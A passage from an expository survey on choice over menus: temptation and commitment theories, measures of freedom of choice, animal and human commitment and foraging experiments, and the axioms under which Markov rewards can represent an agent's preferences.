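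When the agent gives in to temptation, it values Wide as one of Strotz's sophisticated agents would. The theories differ when the agent resists. Gul and Pesendorfer's agent would give up as much as 3 to remove an option it is certain not to take, whereas a sophisticated agent in Strotz's theory would give up nothing, because it would foresee that it was going to take x anyway.

Gul and Pesendorfer also point out that their agent is dynamically consistent. Its preferences over pairs of a menu and a choice, such as "x from Wide", stay the same from morning to lunchtime. They conclude that removing a temptation makes the agent unambiguously better off, whereas in Strotz's theory it helps one self at the expense of another.

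That conclusion assumes that u measures what is good for the person, but her choices between menus show only what she would commit herself to in the morning. If a woman decides against an epidural and then asks for one during labour, her earlier preference may be the less reliable one. The theory also assumes that people choose their menus when nothing tempts them. But a smoker may find it hard today to throw away tomorrow's cigarettes, so someone with a serious self-control problem may show little demand for commitment.

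### Temptations that set betweenness excludes

Under set betweenness, only the most tempting option on a menu can make the menu worse. Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini argue in *Temptation-Driven Preferences* (2009) that this excludes plausible kinds of temptation. For example, a dieter who wants to eat broccoli might prefer each of two menus, broccoli and cake or broccoli and crisps, to a menu with all three. Set betweenness rules this out because the largest menu combines the other two and so cannot be worse than both.

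She might have this preference because she does not know what she will crave. Suppose broccoli is worth 3 to her and either snack is worth 0. On half the days she craves only salt and cannot resist crisps, and on the others she craves only sugar and cannot resist cake. A menu of broccoli and one snack is worth 1.5, because she keeps to her diet half the time. Adding the other snack reduces the menu's value to 0, because she then always gives in. Or she may know what she will crave but find two snacks more tiring to resist than one.

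In their other example, the dieter may be glad to have low-fat frozen yogurt on a menu that has to include ice cream, because she can take it as a compromise when a craving comes. But she also prefers a menu of broccoli and yogurt to one with only yogurt, because she might keep to her diet. Gul and Pesendorfer's formula cannot produce both preferences. If adding broccoli improves a menu of yogurt, their agent is certain to choose broccoli over yogurt, so adding yogurt to a menu that contains broccoli can only make resisting harder.

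The two preferences are compatible if temptation strikes only some of the time. In the 2009 paper's example, broccoli is worth 6 to the dieter, yogurt 4 and ice cream 0, and she is tempted half the time. Their respective temptation values are then 0, 6 and 8. On a day without temptation she eats broccoli. On a day with temptation, a menu of broccoli and ice cream is worth 0 to her, and adding yogurt raises this to 10 − 8 = 2. Averaged over both kinds of day, yogurt raises the value of the menu from 3 to 4. (The paper prints 5 instead of 4, but its formula gives 4, and the preference is the same either way.)

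Gul and Pesendorfer had mentioned cumulative and random temptations but left them out to stay close to the standard model. Dekel and colleagues replace set betweenness with two weaker conditions. The first is that every menu contains an option that the person would be at least as happy to commit to as to keep the whole menu. The second is roughly that if adding an option improves a menu, she must sometimes choose that option, so if a better one is available, she would strictly prefer to commit to the better one. Together with the standard axioms, these conditions allow several temptations and uncertainty about which of them she will face, but no uncertainty about what is best for her.

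This matters in practice because people can rarely restrict one option without affecting others. Dekel and colleagues describe someone who commits herself to saving so that she will not overspend. If she is also tempted to put off home repairs, having less money to spend may strengthen that temptation. They also argue that uncertainty is needed to explain why people commit themselves more than they turn out to need, or too little to change what they do.

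### Valuing choice itself

An agent with uncertain tastes or facing temptation has reason to care about y because y may affect what the agent later chooses or how the agent feels. The economist and philosopher Amartya Sen argued from the 1980s that having a choice can matter apart from such effects. In his best-known example, a person who fasts and a person who has no food may eat equally little, but only the first has chosen not to eat. Taking away the food would leave the fasting person just as hungry but unable to fast.

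Pattanaik and Xu tried to measure freedom of choice with three axioms:

- All menus with a single option offer the same freedom, because none of them offers a choice.
- A menu with two options offers more freedom than a menu with only one of them.
- Adding the same new option to two menus, or removing an option that both contain, does not change which of them offers more freedom.

They proved that the only ranking that satisfies these axioms is by number of options. The menus {a} and {b} are equally free, and they remain so when the same further options are added to both. Swapping one option for another therefore never changes a menu's freedom, so all menus of the same size are equally free. Similarly, {a, b} offers more freedom than {a}, and this remains true when the same further options are added to both, so an extra option always increases freedom. Wide therefore has a score of 2 and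 Narrow a score of 1, whatever x and y are.

If we measure freedom by counting options, a choice between two excellent jobs is no freer than a choice between two terrible ones. Sen objected that we cannot judge how much freedom people have without considering what they have reason to value. Counting also ignores how similar the options are. If a commuter can travel only by train, offering her a blue car adds as much freedom by this measure as offering her a second train that differs only in colour. Pattanaik and Xu were aware of this difficulty. It comes from the axiom about adding the same option to two menus, since a blue car adds more variety to a menu with a train than to a menu with a red car. The score also depends on how finely we divide up the options, so a shop with forty brands of the same cereal could be counted as offering one option or forty.

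A defender of the axioms can reply that they measure only the amount of freedom, which an agent should weigh against the quality of the options. One simple rule takes the value of the best option and adds a bonus k for each option in the set. If k = 1, Wide is worth 12 and Narrow is worth 11, so the agent would accept a loss of up to 1 in x to keep y. But y would add the same bonus even if it were worthless, so the rule has the same problems as counting options.

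In 1994 Walter Bossert, Pattanaik and Xu studied rules that rank sets of options by one criterion and use the other only to break ties. An agent that compares the best options first, and counts options only to break ties, prefers Wide to Narrow but would not accept any loss in x to keep y. If the value of x can vary continuously, no single number can represent this ranking, because any positive bonus for Wide would outweigh a small enough loss in x, and a bonus of zero would leave the agent indifferent.

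### What a larger state can absorb

A larger state space can fully account for both the council's dam and Kreps's uncertain tastes. In both cases, the reward depends only on what the agent receives in each state, and an unchosen option matters only because the agent might have taken it in other circumstances.

For a single choice from a finite menu, Kreps's two conditions identify exactly which preferences over menus a list of possible tastes can represent. Adding an option never lowers the best available value under any taste, so no list of tastes can produce a preference for Narrow over Wide. The approach therefore can't account for temptation. The condition on useless additions excludes some other preferences. Suppose someone sees no point in adding tea to a menu of only water, but would add it to a menu of water and coffee because she enjoys deciding between tea and coffee. A list of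 tastes can't represent her preferences, because if tea is never better than water under any taste, it can't improve the longer menu either.

Gorno (2016), in *Additive representation for preferences over menus in finite choice settings*, relaxes both conditions and still obtains a sum. The proof is simple if the sum may also subtract maxima. For every non-empty set T of options, take the utility that assigns 1 to members of T and 0 to everything else. Its maximum over a menu is 1 if the menu contains a member of T and 0 otherwise. This gives as many functions on menus as there are non-empty menus, and none of them is a linear combination of the others, so adding and subtracting multiples of them can produce any values for the menus. But the subtracted terms do not describe tastes that the agent may later act on. In Gul and Pesendorfer's formula, the subtracted term measures how tempting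 the menu's most tempting option is, and it lowers the menu's value even if the agent does not choose that option.

A Markov decision process can still include this penalty for resisting y. The state records the menu, so "x with nothing to resist" and "x after resisting y" are different outcomes, with a reward of 10 in Narrow and 7 in Wide. An agent that maximises reward then correctly chooses Narrow. The proof that an extra option never hurts does not apply, because adding y lowers the reward for x.

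This is fairly easy to accept for temptation, because resisting takes effort and the agent may feel the strain. If the modeller can describe the craving as a separate state, the reward can depend on the craving instead of on y. The availability of y then changes what happens to the agent, much as the standing bridge changes what the invader does.

An agent that values choice for its own sake is harder to accommodate, although its choices between menus may suggest otherwise. Ranking menus by their number of options satisfies both of Kreps's conditions, as does any other ranking in which each extra option is a strict improvement. The condition on useless additions holds trivially, because no addition is useless. An observer who sees only the agent's menu choices can therefore always describe it as uncertain about its tastes.

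This description fails if the agent is certain to take x. The agent then gets the same item at the same time and under the same taste in both Wide and Narrow, so a reward that depends only on these things gives both environments the same total. To rank Wide first, the reward must differ between taking x when y was available and taking x when it was the only option. Sen draws this distinction explicitly in his account of fasting. If the person merely enjoys choosing, a modeller could reward the enjoyment, but Sen claims that the choice has value apart from how it feels.

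If a reward can depend on unchosen options, it can reproduce any complete and transitive ranking of a finite set of menus, so saying that the agent maximises reward rules out very little about how it chooses between menus. John Broome, whose version of the Abraham story raised a similar problem, proposed in *Weighing Goods* (1991) that theorists should treat two outcomes as different only if it can be rational to prefer one to the other. By this rule, fasting and starving are different outcomes, and so are eating broccoli in peace and eating it next to a cake. If y neither tempts the agent nor has any use, whether x from Wide differs from x from Narrow depends on whether it is reasonable to care about having a choice. A Markov decision process can represent either answer, so using one to model the choice doesn't show which answer is right.

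## What animals and people do, from the 1970s

Theories of discounting, temptation and flexibility differ on which agents will give something up to remove an option and which will do so to keep one. Since the 1970s, experimenters have tested these theories on pigeons, rats, monkeys and people. The results are evidence of how well each theory describes behaviour, and they can show what an agent would have to want or believe for its choices to make sense. They do not settle what is rational, because an agent that departs from a theory of rational choice may be choosing badly.

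### Pigeons that commit themselves

In *Commitment, choice and self-control*, Rachlin and Green (1972) gave pigeons a choice between 2 seconds at a grain hopper immediately and 4 seconds after a 4-second delay. The birds always took the smaller reward. Rachlin and Green then put another choice before this one, between two paths that each began with a wait of T seconds. One path led to the same pair of rewards and the other led only to the larger one. When T was small, the pigeons kept both rewards available and then took the smaller one, but when T was large, they chose the path that led only to the larger reward.

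An exponential discounter would never reverse its preference in this way. Psychologists often use hyperbolic discounting instead, in which a reward of size A after a delay D is worth A/(1 + kD), where k measures impatience. With k = 1, the immediate reward is worth 2 and the delayed one 4/5 = 0.8. T seconds earlier, they are worth 2/(1 + T) and 4/(5 + T), so the larger reward is worth more if T is above 3. A present-biased agent would commit itself to the larger reward however short the wait. The present-bias model fits the pigeons only if rewards within the next few seconds count as immediate.

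Kurth-Nelson and Redish (2012), in *Don't Let Me Do That!*, review work that explains such behaviour by several discount rates operating in one animal. Averaging exponential valuations with different discount factors can produce dynamically inconsistent preferences, even though each valuation is consistent on its own. Suppose an agent averages two such valuations, with discount factors of 0.9 and 0.2. It weights a reward one step away by 0.55 and a reward two steps away by 0.425. Offered 6 at time 1 or 10 at time 2, it prefers the 10 at time 0 (4.25 against 3.3) but the 6 when time 1 arrives (6 against 5.5).

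Over repeated trials, the pigeons could have learned which reward each path led to and discounted it for its delay, without understanding that they were binding themselves. Their behaviour still differs from naive choice, because a naive agent would expect to wait for the larger reward on either path and so have no reason to prefer the restricted one.

In 1974 Ainslie gave ten pigeons a small immediate reward for pecking a key and a larger, delayed one for leaving it alone. Most pecked on more than 95 per cent of trials. When pecking a different key beforehand prevented the small reward from being offered, three of the ten consistently pecked that key, and they ignored it when it had no such effect. *Commitment using punishment* (1996) let pigeons choose a path on which the smaller reward remained available but brought punishment. Pigeons that chose this path sometimes took the smaller reward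 anyway. A sophisticated agent that accepts a penalty as a deterrent never expects to incur it, so these birds had either misjudged their later behaviour or chosen with some randomness.

Hyperbolic discounting also favours patience when an agent chooses for a series of occasions at once. Ainslie (2012), in *Pure Hyperbolic Discount Curves Predict "Eyes Open" Self-Control*, considers four rewards of 10, spaced 10 time units apart, and sets the discounting so that the first is worth 1 when it is 10 units away. Together the four are worth 1.11 with exponential discounting and 2.15 with hyperbolic discounting, because hyperbolic weights fall more slowly at long delays. He reports that Kirby and Guastello tested this idea in 2001 by having students choose between a smaller sum of money sooner and a larger sum later. In one condition the students made five choices several days apart, and in another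 they made one choice for all five occasions. Far more of them took the larger sums when they chose all at once, and the same happened with slices of pizza. Rats drinking sugar water were also more patient when one choice covered the next three trials.

These results support part of Gauthier's case for resolutions, since treating similar occasions alike makes waiting more attractive. But the participants had to treat them alike, and Thoma's objection is about people who are free to treat them differently.

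### Paying to keep doors open

The pigeons gave up an option they would have regretted having. People also do the reverse, giving up earnings to keep options that appear worthless. *Foraging for Alternatives* (Neth, Engelmann and Mayrhofer, 2014) describes a computer game that Shin and Ariely devised in 2004. A player has 100 clicks to use among three rooms, each with its own door. Clicking inside a room earns money, while clicking on a door moves the player to that room and earns nothing. In one version, the doors always stay open. In the other, each door the player is not using shrinks by a fifteenth of its original width with every click, and disappears after 15 clicks without a visit.

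Players switched rooms more often when the doors were shrinking, and they lost more by switching than they could have gained from keeping the doors open. In three of Shin and Ariely's four experiments, the rooms had the same average payoff, so a player who knew this would have stayed in the first room. Shin and Ariely concluded that people dislike losing options as such.

The players did not know the averages, however, and an unexplored room can be worth a visit. Suppose that the current room pays 55 points per click, the next one pays either 50 or 60 with equal probability, and one click inside it is enough to tell which. With n clicks left, staying is worth 55n. Trying the other room, and returning if it is worse, is worth

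½ × 60(n − 1) + ½ × [50 + 55(n − 3)] = 57.5n − 87.5

This is more than 55n when n is above 35. An open door is therefore valuable to this player for most of the game and worthless towards the end. In 2009 Ejova, Navarro and Perfors ran a version with nine options and found that people were more willing to let poor options go when the options were easier to tell apart.

Neth and colleagues then varied what players believed about the environment. Their 63 students each visited three imaginary casinos, where the rooms paid about 50, 55 and 60 points on average, with a lot of overlap. The students read that the machines in one casino paid more the longer a player stayed, those in another paid less, and those in the third stayed the same. In fact, none of the machines changed with use, so differences in how the students played between casinos reflect their beliefs.

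In the supposedly stable casino, students switched rooms an average of 5.5 times if all rooms stayed open and 8.9 times if unvisited rooms could close. At 55 points per switch, the extra switches reduced their winnings by about 190 points, or less than 4 per cent. They gained no information from these switches, since their average payoff per play was no higher than that of students whose rooms stayed open. The threat of closure had a much larger effect in the casino where machines supposedly ran down.

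Neth and colleagues argue that keeping options open may be a sensible adaptation. An animal that depletes its food patch will soon need another one. But playing an instrument or maintaining a friendship becomes more rewarding with time, and someone who divides their effort among many such pursuits may never get far in any. This difference explains why behaviour differed between casinos. It doesn't explain why the threat of losing rooms increased switching about as much in the casino where machines supposedly improved as in the stable one. Even in the casino with declining payoffs, the instructions stated that machines reset whenever a player changed rooms, so players needed only two open rooms to alternate between. A general dislike of losing options, or a habit formed in places where resources do run out, could account for the remaining switches.

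### Choices that make later ones worse

Players in the door game can see which options they are losing, but in another group of experiments the harm a choice does to later options is hidden. Sims, Neth and colleagues (2013) studied one of these, the Harvard game, in *Melioration as Rational Choice*. A player repeatedly chooses between two options, A and B, each of which pays a small sum with a probability that depends on the player's last ten choices. After ten choices of A in a row, A has a 66 per cent chance of paying and B is certain to pay. B is always more likely to pay on the current turn, but choosing it makes both options less likely to pay on later turns. The best strategy is to choose A until the last few turns.

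To see why, suppose each choice of B lowers both chances by 6.6 percentage points for the next ten turns. A player who picks B instead of A gains 0.34 of a payment immediately and loses 10 × 0.066 = 0.66 of a payment later. If only five turns remain afterwards, the loss is 0.33 and B is the better choice.

Most people settle on B too often, and so do pigeons in similar tasks. The psychologist Richard Herrnstein called this tendency melioration, which means choosing whichever option currently gives more reward and ignoring the effect on later rewards. Melioration may also explain why novice typists abandon their training, since looking at the keys is faster at first.

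An impatient reward maximiser would behave the same way. With a discount factor of 0.9 per turn, the later loss in the example counts for 0.39 and A is still the better choice. With a factor of 0.85, it counts for 0.30, so the player should choose B. Some results point to impatience. People recovering from drug addiction and people who score highly on a test of impulsivity choose B more often than others.

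Sims and colleagues propose that a perfectly patient player might also choose B, because the player, unlike the experimenter, does not know how the game works. In a Markov decision process for this game, the state has to record the last ten choices, and a player who has not discovered this is solving the wrong problem. Sims and colleagues built a statistical learner with no strong initial assumptions about the game's structure and gave it the choices and payments that each participant had experienced. The results showed that even long experience of the game could reasonably support the belief that B was better in the long run.

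This undermines the inference that people who meliorate are irrational, but it does not show that they choose B out of ignorance. As that explanation predicts, people choose A more often when a display makes the state of the game easier to see. But giving players information about how the payoffs work has never eliminated melioration completely. Sims and colleagues also take each player's experience as given, without asking whether a rational player would have explored more. Someone who keeps choosing B rarely sees what ten choices of A would bring.

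### Learning when to leave

Charnov's forager should leave a patch when its yield falls to the best long-run average, but the theorem leaves open how an animal could learn that average. Constantino and Daw (2015), in *Learning the opportunity cost of time in a patch-foraging task*, studied the question with a game in which people picked apples from a tree that yielded less with each harvest, or spent time travelling to a fresh one. In the rule that they tested, the forager keeps a running estimate ρ of its reward per second. After an action that takes τ seconds and brings a reward r, it updates the estimate to

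ρ + [1 − (1 − α)^τ] × (r/τ − ρ)

where α is a learning rate between 0 and 1. With α = 0.05 and an estimate of 2 apples per second, a 10-second journey without any reward lowers the estimate to 1.2. Long journeys thus make the forager willing to accept poorer yields and stay longer in each patch. The rule explained people's individual decisions better than standard temporal-difference learning, in which an agent gradually learns the value of each state or action.

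Animals also respond to travel time. In *Monkeys Are More Patient in a Foraging Task*, all four monkeys stayed longer in a patch when leaving it meant a longer delay. The same monkeys appeared less patient when choosing between a small early reward and a larger late one, so a discount factor estimated from such choices may not predict when an animal will leave a patch. Still, *Rats exhibit similar biases in foraging and intertemporal choice tasks* gives some reason to think the two kinds of behaviour are related. Some of the variation in leaving times may come from randomness in choice rather than from preferences, according to *Stochastic choice drives variability in patch foraging decisions in humans and rats*, a reanalysis of three earlier experiments.

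In Charnov's model the forager cannot choose its next patch, but people often can, as when a driver leaves a quiet district for the airport. Zalabak, Bustamante and Kool (2026), in *Model-based planning in structured foraging environments*, recruited 150 people and analysed the choices of 127. Each player spent 30 minutes collecting coins from treasure chests on three islands. Each harvest took 3 seconds and lowered the chest's yield by about 12 per cent. The chest refilled when the player left, but travelling to another island took 10 seconds. Each island's initial yield drifted separately between 5 and 25 coins. Players chose between two boats, which each reached their usual destination 80 per cent of the time and otherwise went to the other island.

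When a player should leave an island depends on what the other islands offer. Suppose her first harvest on an island gave 15 coins. If every later island also starts at 15, she can average at most 2.39 coins per second, or about 7.2 per harvest, and she should leave after six harvests. She should leave after four if the later islands start at 20, and after nine if they start at 10.

Players left sooner when the other islands had recently been rich, and later when those islands had been poor. Zalabak and colleagues also measured how much players planned their journeys. If a boat went off course and reached a rich island, a planner who wanted to return would take the boat that usually went there, while someone who merely repeated rewarded actions would take the same boat again. On a scale from 0 for pure repetition to 1 for pure planning, players averaged 0.52. Those who planned more also responded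 more strongly to the other islands' yields. A rule based only on the average reward and the next harvest better fitted the choices of players below 0.5.

Information about the other islands improved the statistical fit, but the predictors together explained about 37 per cent of the variance with or without it. People therefore seem to adjust a rule based on the average rather than replace it. In simulations, agents that chose fairly consistently also earned most by doing this, giving the other islands a weight of about 0.3 and the overall average 0.7. Very erratic agents did best by ignoring the overall average. Simonelli, Nuzzi and colleagues (2025), in *Human foraging strategies flexibly adapt to resource distribution and time constraints*, similarly found that people change their strategy according to where resources are and how much time they have.

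### Paying to remove a temptation

People also use commitments in the laboratory. In *Restricting Temptations*, participants chose a larger, later reward more often when they could commit themselves in advance than when they had to resist a smaller, immediate one by willpower. More impulsive people benefited most. Studer, Koch and colleagues (2018), in *Conquering the inner couch potato*, found that people also removed small, effortless rewards in advance to help them earn larger ones that required effort. Neither result distinguishes Strotz's theory from Gul and Pesendorfer's, because the theories make different predictions only about people who expect to resist temptation.

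Séverine Toussaert looked for such people in an experiment. The economist Mark Dean summarises it, along with many of the studies below, in his lecture *Temptation and Self Control: Evidence and Applications* (2022). Toussaert's 120 participants had to watch a changing four-digit number for up to an hour and report it at five unpredictable moments, for $2 each time. The temptation was a story that another participant had written about an incredible event in their life. Anyone who read it would be paid for only four of the five reports. Before starting, participants ranked three menus: working without reading the story, working and reading the story, or deciding later.

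Forty-three participants, or 36 per cent, ranked working only first, deciding later second and the story last. Gul and Pesendorfer's theory predicts this ranking for someone who will resist the story but find resisting unpleasant. Random rankings would have produced it in 8 per cent of participants. Only one of the 43 predicted that somebody with the same ranking would read the story if it were available. The number with this ranking fell to 28 when Toussaert took account of how much people would pay for their preferred menu.

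These 28 people seem to support Gul and Pesendorfer, because Strotz's theory gives no reason to pay to remove an option that one is certain to refuse. But a yes-or-no prediction can't reveal a small doubt. Someone who sees a one in ten chance of giving in will predict that she will resist, and in Strotz's theory she would still pay a little to remove the option. Another 34 per cent of the participants most preferred to decide later, as Kreps would expect of people who are unsure what they will want. In another laboratory study, by Houser and colleagues, 48 per cent of participants took up a commitment.

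Commitments outside the laboratory have higher stakes. In 2006 Nava Ashraf, Dean Karlan and Wesley Yin reported on a Philippine savings account whose owners could not withdraw money until they reached a date or savings goal they had chosen. Of 710 bank clients who received the offer, 202, or 28 per cent, opened an account. A year later, average savings had grown by 81 percentage points more among clients who received the offer than in a control group. Since the bank chose at random which clients received the offer, the offer must have raised savings. Why people accepted it is less certain, because a locked account protects money from relatives as well as from its owner.

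Kaur, Kremer and Mullainathan (2015) studied 102 data-entry workers in Mysore, India, for eight months. The workers were paid weekly for each field they typed, and they typed more as payday approached. In some weeks they could also set themselves a target, and would earn only half as much if they missed it. Setting a target could never increase a worker's pay for the same output, yet workers who came to work chose one 36 per cent of the time. Having the option raised daily output by about 120 fields, or 2 per cent. Workers whose output rose most before payday chose targets more often, especially once they had experience.

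This is better evidence of a self-control problem than take-up alone, because the people who chose targets had separately shown that they worked harder for immediate pay. It fits simple present bias less well because, as Dean notes, output rose gradually over the week instead of jumping on payday, and the effect was too large for discounting to explain.

Augenblick and colleagues made a similar comparison in 2015 with 80 people who divided tedious tasks between dates. On average, participants weighted later effort at 0.89 of immediate effort, and later money at 0.97 of immediate money. The 59 per cent who chose a commitment weighted later effort at 0.84, compared with 0.97 for the rest. But few participants would pay for the commitment.

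### Too little commitment, or too much

If temptation is common, the demand for commitments may seem surprisingly low. Take-up of devices that remove options averages 45 per cent in the studies that Dean lists, and ranges from less than 10 per cent to 93 per cent, but economists designed most formal commitment devices themselves. One explanation is that people are naive, meaning that they overestimate their self-control and so see no reason to buy a commitment, even if they need one. In DellaVigna and Malmendier's study of 7,978 gym members, members predicted 9.5 visits a month and made 4.5. Four out of five people with monthly contracts would have saved money by paying for each visit.

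People who only partly foresee their behaviour may choose a commitment that is too weak. Anett John studied another Philippine savings account, whose customers promised regular payments and were charged for missing them. Fifty-five per cent defaulted, mostly soon after opening the account, so unexpected expenses probably do not explain the defaults. Like the pigeons that took the punished reward, these customers chose the commitment and then incurred its penalty.

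Uncertainty is another reason to avoid commitments, as Strotz had suspected. Dean and McNeill tested this with 124 people who did sums for money. One contract paid 20 cents for at least 20 sums, another paid 40 cents for at least 50, and a flexible contract offered both rewards. Thirty-five per cent of participants had preferences that Kreps's theory can explain only by uncertainty about their later tastes, while 6 per cent preferred a more restrictive contract. Some people also used the flexibility they wanted. Of those who strictly preferred the flexible contract to the 50-sum contract, 37 per cent completed only the lower number of sums, compared with 9 per cent of the others.

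Random changes in taste can also look like inconsistency, as Strack and Taubinsky showed in 2022. Dean gives the example of someone who chooses today between an apple and chocolate for tomorrow. If she is not craving sugar tomorrow, the apple will be worth 1 and the chocolate −1. If she is, the apple will be worth 0 and the chocolate 1. Both cases are equally likely, so today the apple is worth ½ on average and the chocolate 0. She chooses the apple but will want to switch half the time, even though her plan was consistent. Strack and Taubinsky proved that, under fairly general conditions, reversals rule out exponential discounting only if the person prefers one option in advance and always prefers the other when the time comes. The pigeons of 1972 meet this standard, since they always took the smaller reward when it was available immediately, but many experiments on people do not.

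Carrera and colleagues found in 2022 that people can choose commitments by mistake. They offered gym members either $80 with no conditions or $80 only if they visited the gym at least a certain number of times in the next month. Between 32 and 64 per cent chose the conditional payment, depending on the number of visits required. But when the condition was to visit *fewer* than a certain number of times, between 27 and 34 per cent still chose it. Few people would want to commit to staying away from a gym, and those who accepted one kind of contract were more likely to accept the other. Noise or misunderstanding could therefore explain much of the take-up in other studies.

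Noise is unlikely to explain all of the demand for these contracts. People who dislike a contract but sometimes choose at random should accept it less than half the time, yet 64 per cent accepted the easiest gym target. Carrera and colleagues also tested whether members wanted to change their own behaviour. Suppose a member expects to visit the gym eight times and can buy the right to receive $1 per visit. If she has no wish to change her behaviour, the right is worth about $8 to her, because any extra visits the dollar induces are ones she barely thinks worth making. If she would pay noticeably more, she must value the extra visits in themselves. On average members paid more, so some of them wanted to influence their later behaviour. A payment per visit also served them better than a strict target when their circumstances changed unpredictably, because it encouraged exercise without punishing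 members who missed a session for a good reason.

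## The reward hypothesis and the axioms behind it, 2004 to 2026

In 2004 the computer scientist Richard Sutton proposed the reward hypothesis, which holds that any goal or purpose can be expressed as maximising the expected total of a single number, the reward, that the agent receives step by step. Pigeons that reverse their preferences and people who pay to influence their own later behaviour are not maximising a single reward with a fixed discount factor. Their inconsistency does not refute the hypothesis because, as Bowling and colleagues point out, having a goal is different from pursuing it well. A counterexample would have to be a goal that someone can reasonably hold and that no reward can express.

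Whether such goals exist depends on what the reward can be a function of and how the agent discounts it. Several theorists have therefore asked which conditions, or axioms, an agent's preferences must satisfy for a reward of a given kind to reproduce them.

### A reward for every history

Suppose that an agent has preferences over histories, and over lotteries that produce different histories with known probabilities. In the 1940s the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern studied preferences that meet four axioms:

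- Completeness: given any two lotteries, the agent prefers one of them or is indifferent.
- Transitivity: if A is at least as good as B, and B is at least as good as C, then A is at least as good as C.
- Independence: the agent's preference between A and B stays the same if there is a fixed chance that it will get C instead, whichever it chooses.
- Continuity: if B ranks between A and C, some lottery over A and C is exactly as good as B.

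They proved that such an agent ranks lotteries by the expected value of some utility u. Bowling and colleagues show that this is enough to construct a reward. The reward for taking step t after history h is the change in utility that the step brings:

r(t; h) = u(h followed by t) − u(h)

The intermediate utilities cancel in the sum of these rewards, leaving the utility of the whole history minus the utility of having no history. Maximising the expected total is therefore the same as following the agent's preferences. So if the reward may depend on the whole history, the reward hypothesis is true of every agent that meets the four axioms.

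In this version of the hypothesis, the reward only restates the agent's preferences one step at a time, so we can't infer anything from its existence except that the agent satisfies the four axioms. An agent might want to enter Narrow if it has seen an odd number of magpies and Wide otherwise, and some reward of this kind would fit it perfectly. The reward can also be impossible to write down. With ten possible steps there are 10²⁰ histories of length 20, and each may need its own number. A Markov reward needs only ten numbers, because it depends only on the latest step. Bowling and colleagues add that an agent with limited memory may be unable to compute a reward that depends on everything it has done.

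### When the latest step is enough

Bowling and colleagues found the condition that makes a Markov reward possible, which they call temporal γ-indifference. Take any step t and any two futures, A and B. The agent must be indifferent between these two lotteries:

- t followed by A with probability 1/(1 + γ(t)), and otherwise B without t
- t followed by B with probability 1/(1 + γ(t)), and otherwise A without t

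The number γ(t) lies between 0 and 1. It may differ from step to step but must not depend on A or B.

When γ(t) = 1, each lottery is a fair coin toss. Both lotteries include t half the time, and both are equally likely to lead to A or B. They differ only in which future t delays, so an agent that does not mind delay should be indifferent. If γ(t) is less than 1, delay matters because putting t in front of two futures shrinks the difference in value between them to γ(t) times its original size, and the lotteries' uneven probabilities compensate for this.

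For example, suppose A is worth 10, B is worth 4, and t is a tiring journey with a reward of −3 and γ(t) = ½. The journey followed by A is worth −3 + ½ × 10 = 2, and the journey followed by B is worth −3 + ½ × 4 = −1. The first lottery is worth ⅔ × 2 + ⅓ × 4 = 8/3, and the second is worth ⅔ × (−1) + ⅓ × 10 = 8/3.

The theorem is that preferences satisfy this axiom and the other four exactly when there is a Markov reward r and a discount factor γ(t) for each step such that

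u(t followed by h) = r(t) + γ(t) u(h)

with the utility of an empty history set to 0. Most of the proof takes one line. If A is the history h and B is the empty history, the two lotteries have equal expected utility only if u(t followed by h) = u(t) + γ(t) u(h), and u(t) is then the reward for t. Conversely, any preferences that follow the formula satisfy the axiom, as the example shows.

An observer can therefore work out the discount factors from the agent's preferences. If taking a step once is worth 10 and taking it twice in a row is worth 19, its discount factor is 0.9. This method fails only when the step is worth nothing by itself, and the observer then has to use a different second step. The theorem also covers agents that care about long-run averages, because Bowling and colleagues count a policy as better if its expected total is ahead from some time onwards. A forager that averages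 3.11 units of food per minute eventually gets ahead of one that averages 3.00 and stays ahead.

*Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making* (Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh, 2022) derives a similar formula from an axiom that is easier to interpret. The axiom requires preferences to be memoryless, meaning that the agent ranks the futures available in a state the same way however it got there. Together with the original four axioms, this implies that every step has a reward and a positive multiplier for everything that follows, and the multiplier may be greater than 1.

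Memorylessness allows some surprising preferences. Suppose that a traveller takes either the coast road, worth 3, or the inland road, worth 2, and then stays in either a good hotel, worth 20, or a basic one, worth 10. The coast road is so exhausting that it multiplies the value of whatever follows by 0.1, while the inland road leaves it unchanged. The coast road followed by the good hotel is therefore worth 3 + 0.1 × 20 = 5, and the inland road followed by the basic hotel is worth 2 + 10 = 12. The traveller prefers the coast road and the good hotel when she considers each choice separately, but she prefers the trip that combines the inland road and the basic hotel to the trip that combines the other two.

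To exclude such cases, Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh replace memorylessness with a stronger axiom, additivity. Roughly, it allows the agent to plan each part of a trip without considering the others. They prove that preferences satisfy additivity and the original four axioms exactly when an undiscounted sum of Markov rewards represents them. A modeller can still reproduce a fixed discount factor of 0.9 by giving the process a one in ten chance of ending at each step.

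An even stronger axiom describes agents that care only about the final state, as in chess but not figure skating. The utility of a path is then φ(end) − φ(start) for some function φ of the states. A one-way move matters to such an agent only because it makes some final states unreachable.

### Policies that no Markov reward singles out

The fifth axiom excludes some sensible goals. Suppose someone can spend each summer and each winter either on the coast or in the mountains, and she wants to visit both every year. A winter in the mountains is worth more to her than a winter on the coast if she spent the summer on the coast, and less if she spent the summer in the mountains. A reward for the winter that depends only on where she spends the winter cannot satisfy both conditions.

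This is a version of an example that Abel and colleagues published in 2021. They divided an agent's policies into acceptable and unacceptable ones and asked whether some Markov reward would give every acceptable policy a higher value than every unacceptable one. Abel and Ho (2026), in *The syntax and semantics of goals*, restate the answer informally, saying that every finite process has some division of its policies that no Markov reward can reproduce.

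The traveller's case is easily solved by recording in the winter state where she spent the summer, so that the winter reward can depend on it. Abel and colleagues described a general procedure of this kind in 2022. But such additions have no natural limit. A modeller who keeps adding whatever the agent turns out to care about may end up with the whole history in the state, and the reward is then the nearly empty one again.

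Adding to the state does not help when the agent's goal concerns places it will never visit, as in another type of example from 2021. Suppose that a walker intends to stay on a ridge for ever, but considers her policy acceptable only if she would help strangers in the valley. As long as she stays on the ridge, a policy under which she would help them produces exactly the same history as one under which she would not, so no reward for what happens can distinguish the two. Bowling and colleagues exclude such goals by assuming that an agent's preferences between policies follow from its preferences between the histories they produce. Pitis has a similar axiom, under which actions that the agent will never have the chance to take are irrelevant.

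This assumption is reasonable if goals are about changing the world, because the walker's attitude to strangers has no effect when she never meets any. Someone who cares about being a generous person could reject it. Parfit's stranded traveller does not need to reject it, because the driver can read his character, so a policy of paying and a policy of not paying lead to different histories.

Finding a reward for a single policy is much easier than finding one for a whole ranking. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh note that a policy is always optimal under a reward of 1 for every action it prescribes and −1 for any other action. A reward built this way for the walker's generous policy also makes the ungenerous one optimal, because the two policies differ only in the valley.

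### A fixed discount factor is not enough

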